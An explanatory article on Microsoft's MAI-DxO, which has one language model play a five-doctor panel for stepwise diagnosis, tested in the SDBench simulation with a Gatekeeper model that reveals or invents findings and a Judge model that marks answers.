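# How Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs a virtual panel of AI doctors

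## What MAI-DxO is and the kind of diagnosis it performs

MAI-DxO is a research system from Microsoft that makes a general-purpose AI model work through a medical case as a panel of doctors would. At each turn, the system can ask questions, order tests or name a diagnosis, and it gets only one attempt at the diagnosis. One of its test cases opens with two sentences about a 29-year-old woman who is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and whom antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The rest of her information is in a case file that the system cannot read, so it has to ask whether she has travelled, or what a scan or a biopsy shows. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) use this patient to illustrate the method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Broad questions come first, then narrower ones until cancer looks likely, then imaging, a biopsy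 and specialist studies that establish the diagnosis.

The reasoning comes from a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue any text it is given, which lets it answer questions and argue a point. The text it is given is called the prompt, and can be a single question or many pages of instructions. In the short, plain prompt that Nori and colleagues wrote for comparison, they tell the model that it is a diagnostic assistant, show it how to write out a question or a test order, and ask it to gather enough information before committing to a diagnosis. An agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result from its surroundings and chooses again.

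MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, meaning the software and prompts that determine which instructions a model gets at each point in such a task and what it has to check before it acts. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's announcement of the system, compare an orchestrator to a conductor. MAI-DxO has the model play five doctors with different jobs who debate each move.

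A differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Sequential diagnosis means working through that list in steps, using each answer or test result to choose the next question or test. King and Nori give the example of a patient with a cough and a fever. The doctor orders and reads blood tests and a chest X-ray before feeling confident that the patient has pneumonia. In doing so, the doctor decides what to find out next and when to stop looking, which written exams rarely test.

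### Why a finished summary makes the task easier

Most tests of medical AI have left both decisions out. The typical exam question gives the complaint, history, physical examination and test results in one paragraph and asks for the answer, often from a list of options. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, says in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Language models now score close to perfect on the United States Medical Licensing Examination and similar exams, but King and Nori argue that such scores overstate what the models can do.

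Whoever writes a case summary has already done much of the diagnosing, because they usually know how the case ended and keep in what mattered. If the summary mentions that the patient keeps parrots, for example, the parrots probably caused the illness.

A case from the 2026 paper on MAI-DxO, described in 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, shows how useful this help can be. For months a patient had suffered repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet containing hardly any fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and confirmed scurvy. A good medical student would probably reach the same diagnosis from a paragraph that listed the surgery, the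 diet and the gum problems together. But few people ask about fruit without a reason to, so much of the work lies in bringing those facts together.

Some outside evidence suggests that models are weaker early in a case than at the end. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) covers a *JAMA Network Open* study in which Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues scored models on five domains of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at drawing up the differential. The study did not test MAI-DxO, so the result applies to it only indirectly. But in stepwise diagnosis, the differential guides which questions to ask, so a model that draws it up badly could do very well on case summaries and still do poorly when it starts with only two sentences about a patient.

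Harder cases alone do not solve the problem. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, drew on the same series of difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Microsoft later used, but they condensed each case into a prompt and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. Microsoft's researchers instead turned the cases into a simulation, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which releases a finding only when the doctor or AI system asks for it.

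A diagnostician who works step by step can make mistakes that cannot show up when all the results are given at the start. One is anchoring, which means clinging to an early idea after the evidence has begun to favor a different one. Another is premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before ruling out the serious alternatives. A diagnostician can also order every test that seems reasonable without asking which results would change anything.

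Nori and colleagues describe a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3, an OpenAI model, focused on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. In its first round of debate, MAI-DxO raised the possibility that the patient had been exposed to a poison in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a toxic alcohol panel then showed raised acetone. MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

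The researchers chose this case by hand from those on which the two systems disagreed, so it shows how anchoring can happen but not how often it does. They also noticed the opposite failing in weaker models, which generated few possible diagnoses and therefore ordered few tests. This kept their testing costs low, but they missed the correct diagnosis.

### From tables of probabilities to language models

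Computer programs for sequential diagnosis are much older than language models. G. Anthony Gorry and G. Octo Barnett published *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* in 1968, and the tradition that grew from such work rests on probability and decision theory. A program of this type keeps a probability for every disease on its list. Whenever a finding comes in, it revises each of them by Bayes' rule:

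P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

P(D) is the probability of the disease before the finding, P(F | D) is the share of patients with the disease who show the finding, and P(F) is the share of all patients under consideration who show it. As an invented example, suppose pneumonia and bronchitis look equally likely, and a certain shadow on the chest X-ray appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients with bronchitis. Seeing the shadow changes the odds from even to 8 to 1 in favour of pneumonia. A fever that 70% of both groups have doesn't change the odds, however noticeable it is.

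The program can do this calculation before anyone orders the test. For each test, it averages over the possible results to estimate how much the test would improve the final decision, then compares that gain with the price. When no remaining test is worth its price, the program stops and gives its diagnosis. Nori and colleagues thought that plain o3 did not weigh the value of information in this way, and that it ordered tests that were reasonable given its current list of possible diagnoses rather than those that would have reduced its uncertainty most for the money.

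Among the early programs that bear directly on MAI-DxO, Pathfinder, a system for pathologists, went furthest in putting this approach into practice. Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman worked on it with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani and others, and their papers on it date from 1984 to 1992. Horvitz is also the last-named author of both MAI-DxO papers, and Pathfinder's influence can be seen in one of the system's five doctor roles, which keeps a short list of diagnoses with a probability for each and revises the probabilities after every new finding.

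Nori and colleagues write that these older systems reached expert level in their own fields but failed to spread, mainly because they took so much labour to build. A program that covers 50 diseases and 100 possible findings needs 5,000 values of P(F | D), even assuming that findings occur independently of each other within any one disease. Specialists had to estimate those values or find them in records, and most of the values were no use when the builders moved on to another branch of medicine.

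Language models avoid the bottleneck because nobody has to fill in a table. A model trained on a great deal of medical writing can suggest causes for bleeding gums, swollen ankles or symptoms in any other specialty, and it can take answers in ordinary prose. In Pathfinder's tradition, probabilities came from a calculation that a critic could check line by line. MAI-DxO loses that check because the model estimates the probabilities itself. The preprint describes updating them "in a Bayesian manner", but this seems to refer to an instruction to the model more than a formula that the software computes.

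### Two papers and two names

MAI-DxO became public in June 2025, through a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed and an announcement by King and Nori on 30 June. The team had developed and tuned the system mainly on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. For the headline results, they ran it on o3, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers. They also tested it on models from Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. At the time, outsiders could not use either the benchmark or the orchestrator.

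The journal version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026 under the same title as the preprint, and Microsoft AI published a companion announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the same day. For this version, the researchers used GPT-5 as the underlying model, then repeated the work on GPT-5.5 with the same prompts and orchestration, so a difference between the two runs cannot come from changes to the panel. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the other models tested came from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and that the two OpenAI models did best.

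The 2026 *Science* paper also filled gaps acknowledged in the 2025 preprint. All 304 cases in the preprint came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks difficult and instructive cases. None of the patients was healthy or had a trivial condition, so Nori and colleagues could not tell how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that was not there, or how well it would handle everyday illness. The *Science* paper adds cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of emergency department records. IT之家 describes these cases as common reasons for an emergency visit in the United States.

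In the preprint, the doctors could not use search engines, reference works or AI tools, partly because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. Reuters reports that the general physicians in the newer comparison used textbooks and the internet.

Other researchers can now run the benchmark. *SDBench*, the project website by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, provides code for the simulation and for a plain diagnostic agent to test in it. Using the journal cases requires a licence, and using the hospital cases requires data-access training and a signed agreement. The code comes with five invented cases that anyone can try.

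The preprint expands MAI-DxO as "MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator", and the announcement expands it as "Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator". MAI is Microsoft AI, the company's AI division, and "Dx" is medical shorthand for diagnosis. The *Science* paper calls the same system DxO.

MAI-DxO works entirely through prompts and the software around them; it is not a medical model that Microsoft trained. It does not change the underlying model's weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so the medical knowledge comes from OpenAI's model or whichever other company's model it runs on. In the design that Nori and colleagues describe, a single model plays all five doctors, although King and Nori write of orchestrating multiple language models, which could suggest five separate AI systems.

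They see a practical advantage in keeping the layer separate, because a hospital could adopt a newer model without rebuilding its diagnostic system. But all five doctors rely on the same underlying model, so they share any gap in its knowledge. Microsoft is also building a model specifically for healthcare with Mayo Clinic, which will be used first in the clinic's own hospitals and practices.

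## How the simulation answers questions and marks the diagnosis

MAI-DxO was tested on real, already solved cases, with no patients taking part. When the system asked a question or ordered a scan, it got a reply from the Gatekeeper, a language model with access to the full case file. Nori and colleagues built SDBench around this exchange so that an AI system, or a doctor typing into a chat window, could work through a case from the beginning. At the end, another language model, the Judge, compared the diagnosis with the published one, and separate software estimated what the medical tests would have cost.

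### From the opening summary to the diagnosis

A case opens with a summary of two or three sentences. In one case from May 2025, a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina has a fever and low blood oxygen. Imaging has shown cloudy patches in his lungs, and red cells make up 56.9% of his blood by volume, more than normal. The summary leaves out his travels, his job, the rest of his blood results and everything his doctors did next.

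The diagnostician, human or AI, can then ask questions, order tests or give a single diagnosis, which ends the case. Questions are in everyday language, can be asked several at a time, and can cover the physical examination as well as the patient's history. The baseline prompt forbids asking questions and ordering tests in the same turn, so a model has to wait for the replies to one before requesting the other.

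Test orders have to be specific. The Gatekeeper refuses a request for "blood work" but answers one for a complete blood count, the standard tally of red cells, white cells and platelets. If it accepted the vague order, the Gatekeeper, which has access to the diagnosis, would have to choose which results to reveal.

In the preprint, the Gatekeeper is o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model given rules that physicians devised. Its prompt contains the entire file, including the final diagnosis, but it may release only what a clinician could get from the question asked or test ordered. Imaging results, for example, stay hidden until someone orders the imaging. The Gatekeeper gives out pathognomonic findings, which only one disease produces, only in reply to the exact confirmatory test. It also reports findings without interpreting them. If a CT scan shows enlarged lymph nodes in the chest,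 the Gatekeeper can describe their size and position but should not tell the diagnostician whether they look like cancer.

The simulation answers questions about the patient's history in the language of a medical record, and Nori and colleagues call it an "oracle". Unlike a real patient, an oracle doesn't forget, confuse dates or lie. When MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer, for instance, a model reading the file reported that the patient had drunk it, which a real patient might well have denied.

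### Why the Gatekeeper invents results

A published case report contains only the tests that the patient's doctors ordered and the authors chose to include. Anyone who works through the case differently soon asks for something the report lacks. In early trials with physicians and language models, Nori and colleagues found that a significant share of requests were for missing details or results. At first, the Gatekeeper answered these requests with "Not Available".

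The reply "Not Available" gave information away. Suppose a doctor suspects a thyroid disorder and orders hormone levels. A real laboratory would send back numbers, quite possibly normal ones. From "Not Available", the doctor can infer that nobody who knew the case thought the thyroid worth mentioning, so it is probably not the answer. A diagnostician who knew very little medicine could learn to use these gaps to rule out diagnoses. The researchers also thought that the reply discouraged sensible lines of inquiry that the original doctors hadn't followed.

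They therefore had the Gatekeeper make up the missing result. A synthetic finding has to be consistent with the rest of the case, and the reply doesn't mark it as invented. The doctor who orders a thyroid hormone test now gets believable levels and has to interpret them.

Evidence from another benchmark suggests that such gaps are common. In MedR-Bench, models can also request examinations from a simulator that works from published case reports, but this simulator gives a standard sentence when the information is missing. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, analysed seven models' conversations about 957 reports. In 80.3% of the 5,719 conversations where a model received at least one reply and carried on, the first reply contained that sentence, nearly always alongside text about another item the model had requested. The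 NEJM cases in SDBench run to several pages and may have fewer gaps, but if the rate there is similar, diagnosticians often work with invented evidence.

Li and colleagues then checked whether conversations ran longer when the first reply contained the sentence. MedR-Bench forces a model to give its final diagnosis in its fifth response, so they counted how often a conversation got that far. Conversations whose first reply contained the sentence reached the limit more often, by 6.4 percentage points on average across the seven models. The reports that lack results may also take longer to solve, which could produce this difference even if missing information doesn't keep models searching. When the researchers adjusted for the report as well as the model, comparing conversations about the same patient's case, the difference fell to 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7,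 so it could easily be zero.

This isn't evidence for or against the decision to drop "Not Available". A model could respond to the hint by asking about something other than the thyroid for just as many turns, so the change wouldn't show up in a count of turns. Measuring the hint's effect would require running the same models on the same cases with both kinds of Gatekeeper and comparing their diagnoses.

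### Whether invented results give the answer away

Invented results can leak clues about the diagnosis. The Gatekeeper has the final diagnosis in its prompt when it writes a synthetic finding, and language models tend to write text that fits what is already in their prompt. If the diagnosis is lymphoma and the diagnostician orders a blood enzyme test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper may report a raised level because lymphoma often raises that enzyme.

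Hiding the diagnosis from the Gatekeeper would cause a different problem, because the Gatekeeper needs some information about the disease to keep its results consistent with it. If the file for the scurvy patient in the 2026 paper had no vitamin C level, for example, a Gatekeeper without the diagnosis might well invent a normal one and so rule out the correct answer.

The two papers describe the aim differently. The preprint describes a synthetic finding as "what would likely have been found had the test been performed". The *Science* paper describes synthetic results as "diagnostically neutral", which is a stricter standard if taken literally. By Bayes' rule, a neutral result doesn't change the odds between the true disease and its rivals, because it is equally likely under each, as the fever was in the example of pneumonia and bronchitis. A likely result may not be neutral. For example,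 a real laboratory would probably have found the lymphoma patient's raised enzyme, which would shift the odds.

Strict neutrality also has a drawback, because a diagnostician who orders a good test that the original doctors skipped would learn nothing from it and would have to find the answer by a route closer to theirs. So it is hard to see how the benchmark could fully reward original thinking and also fully protect the answer.

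Nori and colleagues asked a panel of physicians to review 508 of the simulation's replies, some real and some synthetic. The reviewers looked for hints at the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations that went beyond the objective result, and findings that point to only one disease and came too early. They flagged eight replies as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

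This is good evidence against blatant leaks, but it doesn't rule them out. Finding none in 508 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, by the usual 95% limit. Doctors in the preprint made about 14 requests per case, so a 0.6% rate would mean a leak in roughly one case in twelve. Some of the 508 replies also gave real findings, so fewer than 508 tested invented ones.

The review is much weaker evidence against small leaks, because the reviewers were looking for inappropriate replies and a slightly raised enzyme is an appropriate one. But small leaks add up. If five independent results are each 1.5 times as likely under the published disease as under its main rival, together they multiply the odds of the published disease over that rival by about 7.6, though none would look suspicious on its own.

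Doctors, plain models and MAI-DxO all got their answers from the same kind of Gatekeeper, so leaks of this sort would raise everyone's score and distort the absolute accuracy figures more than the gaps between competitors. But the effect would not be perfectly even, because whoever orders more tests that aren't in the case file receives more invented results.

### How the Judge marks a diagnosis

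Doctors can describe one condition in several ways, so the benchmark cannot mark a diagnosis just by checking whether the words match. Nori and colleagues give the example of "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's lining or valves, and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus", which names the bacterium. In their view, doctors using either term could treat the patient identically.

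The Judge, which is o3 in the preprint, has the full case file and a marking scheme that physicians wrote. It compares the submitted diagnosis with the published one on the core disease, its cause, its location in the body, and how specific and complete the answer is. Then it gives a mark from 1 to 5. The invented examples below are for a case in which the published diagnosis is endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*.

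| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a correct and more specific version of it | *Staphylococcus aureus* endocarditis of the mitral valve |
| 4 | The right core disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong | Bacterial endocarditis |
| 3 | The right general category, with a major error in cause, site or specificity, or with an unrelated diagnosis added | Fungal endocarditis |
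| 2 | A superficial resemblance only | A leaking heart valve, with no cause given |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Kidney stones |

A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The researchers chose this threshold because a diagnosis marked 4 would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one, while an error marked 3 would change the further investigations or the patient's outlook. In the example, a doctor who believed the diagnosis of fungal endocarditis would prescribe antifungal drugs for a bacterial infection.

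The Judge still has to decide whether a missing detail would change the treatment, and that medical judgment can be hard. For example, a strict marker could argue that "bacterial endocarditis" deserves only a 3, because doctors treat staphylococci and streptococci with different antibiotics.

The scheme also penalizes hedging. An answer that names the correct disease together with an unrelated one gets a 3, which counts as wrong. McDuff and colleagues let their models list ten candidates for each case, so their scores measure something quite different from SDBench's.

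To see whether the Judge marked diagnoses as doctors would, Microsoft's in-house physicians independently marked 112 of them. For each of the 56 cases in the test set, they marked one diagnosis from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and one from a doctor who had taken part. The researchers then reduced all the marks to correct or incorrect. The Judge and the physicians disagreed on five diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the Judge had been too strict.

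The preprint reports the agreement as Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for the agreement two markers would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of diagnoses on which the markers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two markers each pass 90% of diagnoses, they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72.

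Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. Much of this gap could come from how kappa is calculated, rather than from the Judge being less reliable when it marks the AI system. MAI-DxO was right most of the time, so the markers would often have agreed by chance, which makes each disagreement lower kappa more. With 56 diagnoses and chance agreement of 82%, changing a single verdict moves kappa by about 0.1.

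The physicians' check also matters because, in the preprint's headline results, o3 marked diagnoses that o3 had produced, and a model might favour answers that resemble its own. In most of its disagreements with the physicians, o3 had marked a correct answer as wrong, which makes serious favouritism unlikely. But the sample was small, and the doctors who checked it worked for Microsoft.

### Two sets of cases

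The NEJM cases are clinicopathological conferences, in which doctors reason through a difficult case before the pathologist's findings establish the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a teratoma, a type of tumour.

The *Science* paper adds 325 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV-ED. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of about 425,000 emergency department stays at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2011 and 2019. Nori and colleagues write on the project website that these case files are closer in form to discharge summaries, which hospitals write when patients leave. Nobody selected the cases for their teaching value. But a discharge summary may include few details about normal test results, in which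 case the Gatekeeper has to invent more of them.

In the preprint, the researchers split the NEJM cases by date. They used the 248 older cases, the validation set, while developing MAI-DxO. They kept the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, as a hidden test set and didn't run anything on them until the method was final. The doctors worked only on these 56 cases.

The hidden cases guard against overfitting, in which a system becomes too closely fitted to the cases its developers used. MAI-DxO doesn't change the model's weights, but people who keep adjusting prompts until the scores rise may still be fitting them to quirks of those cases. Recent cases also guard against memorization. Some models may have trained on the journal's cases despite its paywall, but most of the test set was published after the training data of the preprint's models ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on the hidden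 cases as on the others, and it kept its advantage over plain models.

The protection against memorization weakens as models get newer. A case from 2024 may be too recent to be in o3's training data but old enough to be in GPT-5.5's. The emergency records should be less likely to have been memorized, since they are not openly available.

The published results seem to cover 304 NEJM cases, with the training cases counted separately. The project website lists training, validation and test sets and gives the results as covering validation and test together. The preprint's 248 validation cases and 56 test cases add up to 304. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, also gives the figure of 304 but doesn't mention the division into sets.

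If so, just over four-fifths of the NEJM cases behind the headline accuracy were open to the developers while they built the system. There is little sign that this inflated the 2025 results, because the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 hidden cases than on all 304. Under the website's rule, the results on the emergency admissions would also combine validation and test cases.

Outsiders can now examine much of this. 박 reports that Microsoft is also releasing the algorithm that estimates costs, and the project website links to the prompts for the Gatekeeper and the Judge. A team with access to the cases could rewrite the rule on synthetic findings and measure how much the scores change. Rerunning MAI-DxO would be harder, because the only agent the website links to is the plain one, which uses GPT-5 by default. Nori and colleagues advise against using the five invented cases to report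 how well a system diagnoses.

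## The five doctor roles and what each one does

In MAI-DxO, five doctor roles split the work of choosing the next question or test and deciding when to stop. Nori and colleagues designed the panel with advice from physicians, and they define each role in a sentence in the preprint. 字母榜, writing about the *Science* version, lists the same five roles with the same limits of three diagnoses and three tests per round. The full instructions are harder to find because their project website doesn't link to the panel's prompts.

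A transcript in the preprint's appendix gives some idea of how the roles work in practice. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, whose scans show thickened soft tissue around her heart and large blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen. The researchers ran MAI-DxO on her case on 26 June 2025, the day the journal published it. The system asked questions for three turns and then ordered tests twice. Each turn includes a few lines of discussion, most of them under the doctors' names. This is a tiny sample, but some of the lines differ from the role definitions.

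### Dr. Hypothesis

Dr. Hypothesis keeps the differential diagnosis, a list of the three most likely conditions with a probability for each. This role bases the list on the opening summary and the Gatekeeper's replies, and revises the probabilities after every new finding. The other roles need the list to do their jobs.

A written list guards against anchoring and premature closure because it keeps the second and third diseases in view even when the first looks convincing. In the woman's case, the first list started with IgG4-related disease, an immune condition that causes swelling and scarring in many organs. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the bones and around the organs, was second, and lymphoma was third. A blood test for IgG4, an antibody that is often high in IgG4-related disease, came back normal. The new list had Erdheim-Chester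 disease first, lymphoma second and IgG4-related disease third.

Moving IgG4-related disease down the ranking without removing it was sensible, because many patients with the disease have normal IgG4 levels. Erdheim-Chester disease was also the published diagnosis. But the normal IgG4 level that changed the panel's ranking was a synthetic finding, made up by the Gatekeeper.

The list in the transcript has no probabilities, and its heading is "Lead-Dx Summary" instead of Dr. Hypothesis's name. The model may have worked out probabilities in reasoning that isn't in the transcript, or it may only have ranked the diseases.

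A language model working from a list of three diseases can still reread the case and add one it had not considered before. In the hand sanitizer case, Dr. Hypothesis suggested a poison because of when the symptoms began. A list of three would seriously handicap an older probability program, because under Bayes' rule a disease that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the tests find. The program would need an entry for "something else" and a way to decide what that might be.

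### How a test result should change the list

To illustrate what revising the probabilities "in a Bayesian manner" would involve, suppose a patient has one of three diseases, A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A test is positive in 90% of patients with A, 20% with B and 10% with C.

Before the result arrives, the chance that it will be positive is the sum of three products:

P(positive) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.53

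If the test is positive, the new probability of A is its share of that total:

P(A | positive) = 0.45 / 0.53 ≈ 0.85

If the test is negative, the calculation uses the share of patients with each condition who test negative, which is 10% for A, 80% for B and 90% for C. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.18, which add up to 0.47, so the probability of A falls to 0.05 / 0.47, or about 0.11.

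| Disease | Before the test | Patients who test positive | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.30 | 20% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.20 | 10% | 0.04 | 0.38 |

The table gives both possible outcomes, but whoever orders the test has to judge its worth before knowing which will happen. One way to do this is to measure uncertainty in bits. A bit is the amount of uncertainty in a fair coin toss, or in a choice between two equally likely diseases. Four equally likely diseases make two bits, because settling which one the patient has would take two yes-or-no questions that each halve the list. When the probabilities are unequal, the formula is

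H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each disease and the sum covers all of them. At the start, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.49 bits. A positive result would leave 0.73 bits and a negative one 1.37. Weighting these by the chance of each result gives the uncertainty that the doctor can expect to have left:

0.53 × 0.73 + 0.47 × 1.37 ≈ 1.03 bits

So the doctor can expect the test to remove about 0.45 bits of uncertainty. A test that was equally likely to be positive in all three diseases would remove none.

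Bits do not measure everything that matters to a patient. In the example, a negative result removes only about 0.12 bits, yet it moves A from first place to last, which could stop a doctor from starting the wrong treatment. The formula also does not account for how serious each disease is. A doctor would probably want to rule out a 4% chance of a torn aorta before settling which of two mild infections the patient had, even if the second question involved more bits. Older programs for sequential diagnosis could allow for this by assigning a value to each treatment outcome as well as a probability to each disease.

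Microsoft's researchers prompt the model to reason this way, but nothing published shows it doing the calculation. The transcript contains no figures for how often each disease produces a positive result, and no estimate of how much the panel would learn from a test. According to 박, Microsoft says the system precisely measures the expected value and cost of tests. The preprint describes a way to estimate costs, but on expected value it contains only the instructions to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Test-Chooser.

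The model may still choose well. Experienced doctors rarely do this arithmetic either, and many of them order sensible tests.

### Dr. Test-Chooser

Dr. Test-Chooser takes the list that Dr. Hypothesis ranked from the existing evidence and picks up to three tests per round that best separate the diseases at the top. To do this, it has to predict which new evidence would change the ranking. Choosing tests this way should counter plain o3's habit of ordering reasonable tests that weren't the most informative.

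The panel's first test order only partly fits that description. The summary above the doctors' names had already picked the IgG4 blood test as the decisive one. Under the name Dr. Test-Chooser, the model added a blood count, a metabolic panel and two measures of inflammation. Its stated reasons were to check the patient's blood cells, kidneys and liver and to measure her inflammation. None of them was about telling the three diseases apart. The added tests were cheap and needed only one blood sample, and many real doctors would have ordered them too, but they are closer to a routine safety check than to the role's defined job.

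The second order fits better. The summary called for a biopsy, and Dr. Test-Chooser added X-rays of the thigh and shin bones because Erdheim-Chester disease typically hardens the shafts of these bones in both legs. It also asked for a genetic test on the biopsy tissue, which could confirm the disease and help doctors choose a treatment.

The limit of three still allowed more than three tests. The first order had three lines, but one combined the blood count with the metabolic panel and another combined two measures of inflammation, the erythrocyte sedimentation rate and C-reactive protein, so the patient had five tests. A panel could also count the evidence from the two inflammation measures twice. Both tend to rise with inflammation, so when one is high, the other is likely to be high too. A model that treated them as independent clues would become too confident.

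Ordering several tests at once also means choosing the later ones before seeing the first result, which may make them unnecessary. Nori and colleagues tried limiting MAI-DxO, running on o3, to one request at a time on the 56 test cases. It diagnosed 83.9% of them correctly, the same as when it could make several requests together, but the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. They kept the batches for their main results because the clinicians who reviewed the benchmark thought them more realistic. Patients would rather give blood once than three times, and they don't want to wait for each result before the doctor orders the next test.

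### Dr. Challenger

Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis. It looks for signs that the panel has anchored on an early idea, points out evidence that doesn't fit, and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. It is deliberately one-sided, unlike Dr. Hypothesis, which is supposed to weigh all the evidence fairly.

字母榜 gives the example of a diagnosis that explains a patient's weak legs but not the bleeding gums. The panel could finish sooner by treating the gums as a separate, minor problem. Dr. Challenger's job is to insist that the panel either explain both symptoms with the same diagnosis or consider another disease. The diagnosis in the scurvy case depended on this kind of leftover symptom.

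Dr. Challenger and Dr. Test-Chooser will often propose the same test. In the invented example, the test that separates the three diseases could also lower A's probability from 0.5 to 0.11. The two roles differ more when one disease is much more likely than the others. If A already had a probability of 0.95, with 0.03 for B and 0.02 for C, only about a third of a bit of uncertainty would remain, so Dr. Test-Chooser would expect little information from any test. Dr. Challenger would still look for evidence that could show A was wrong. This is useful if the 0.95 came from anchoring, because the calculation of bits takes the probabilities as given.

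In the transcript, Dr. Challenger is milder than the definition suggests. Before the first test order, the model, writing as Dr. Challenger, wrote that bone involvement could make Erdheim-Chester disease (the correct diagnosis) the leading one, but agreed that the IgG4 test should come first because it was quicker and cheaper. Before the second order, it wrote that the leading diagnosis would change if the biopsy looked like lymphoma, and that the bone X-rays would still help because lymphoma seldom produces the same pattern.

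Both comments specify in advance a finding that would change the ranking, which makes that finding harder to explain away later. Neither cites evidence already in the record that counts against the leading diagnosis, although doing so is part of the role.

Nori and colleagues read through cases where MAI-DxO and plain o3 disagreed. They credit Dr. Challenger and the explicit list of hypotheses for cases in which MAI-DxO moved away from an early hypothesis and o3 did not. The preprint does not report a run without Dr. Challenger, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from this role.

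### Dr. Stewardship

Dr. Stewardship reviews the proposed tests for cost. It recommends a cheaper test when that test would be just as useful for the diagnosis, and it can veto an expensive one that is unlikely to reveal much. Dr. Test-Chooser judges the same tests only by how well they would distinguish between the possible diseases. Without a separate review of cost, a panel could justify almost any scan, because nearly every scan has some chance of finding something.

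Choosing between two equally informative tests is easy, but more often the cheaper test is also less informative. Suppose the test in the invented example costs $1,000, and an alternative costs $50 but is positive in 80%, 30% and 20% of patients with A, B and C. By the same calculation, the doctor can expect the alternative to remove about 0.23 bits of uncertainty, roughly half as much as the original test but ten times as much per dollar. A panel that always chose by this ratio could keep ordering cheap tests and never order the biopsy that would settle the diagnosis. The preprint's definition only covers alternatives that are "diagnostically equivalent", so the model has to weigh price against information itself when the cheaper test is less informative.

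Nori and colleagues report that, in practice, Dr. Stewardship made the panel consider whether it could get the same information for less money, especially by asking the patient, and did not reject expensive tests outright. This influence matters because none of the five roles is defined as responsible for choosing questions, and a question can replace a whole series of tests, as it did in the hand sanitizer case.

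Dr. Stewardship approved both orders for the woman with swelling. The reasons given for the first were that the tests were cheap, that there were no more than three and that none was a duplicate. The second order included a needle biopsy from deep in the abdomen, which the model's output described as essential under a "tissue-proof rule" that the preprint does not explain. Presumably the prompt requires a tissue sample before the panel settles on certain diagnoses. If so, the actual instructions contain much more than five short job descriptions.

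### Dr. Checklist

Dr. Checklist checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent. The mistakes it looks for are mostly clerical, but they can waste a turn or spoil a case. The Gatekeeper would refuse a vague order such as "blood work", and the software that estimates costs could misread a garbled test name. The panel might also order a test for a disease it had dropped from the list.

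Like Dr. Checklist, Dr. Challenger looks for faults in the panel's reasoning, but for medical ones. Dr. Checklist would have no reason to object if the panel confidently pursued the wrong disease, as long as its list was tidy and its tests were correctly named and all supported that disease.

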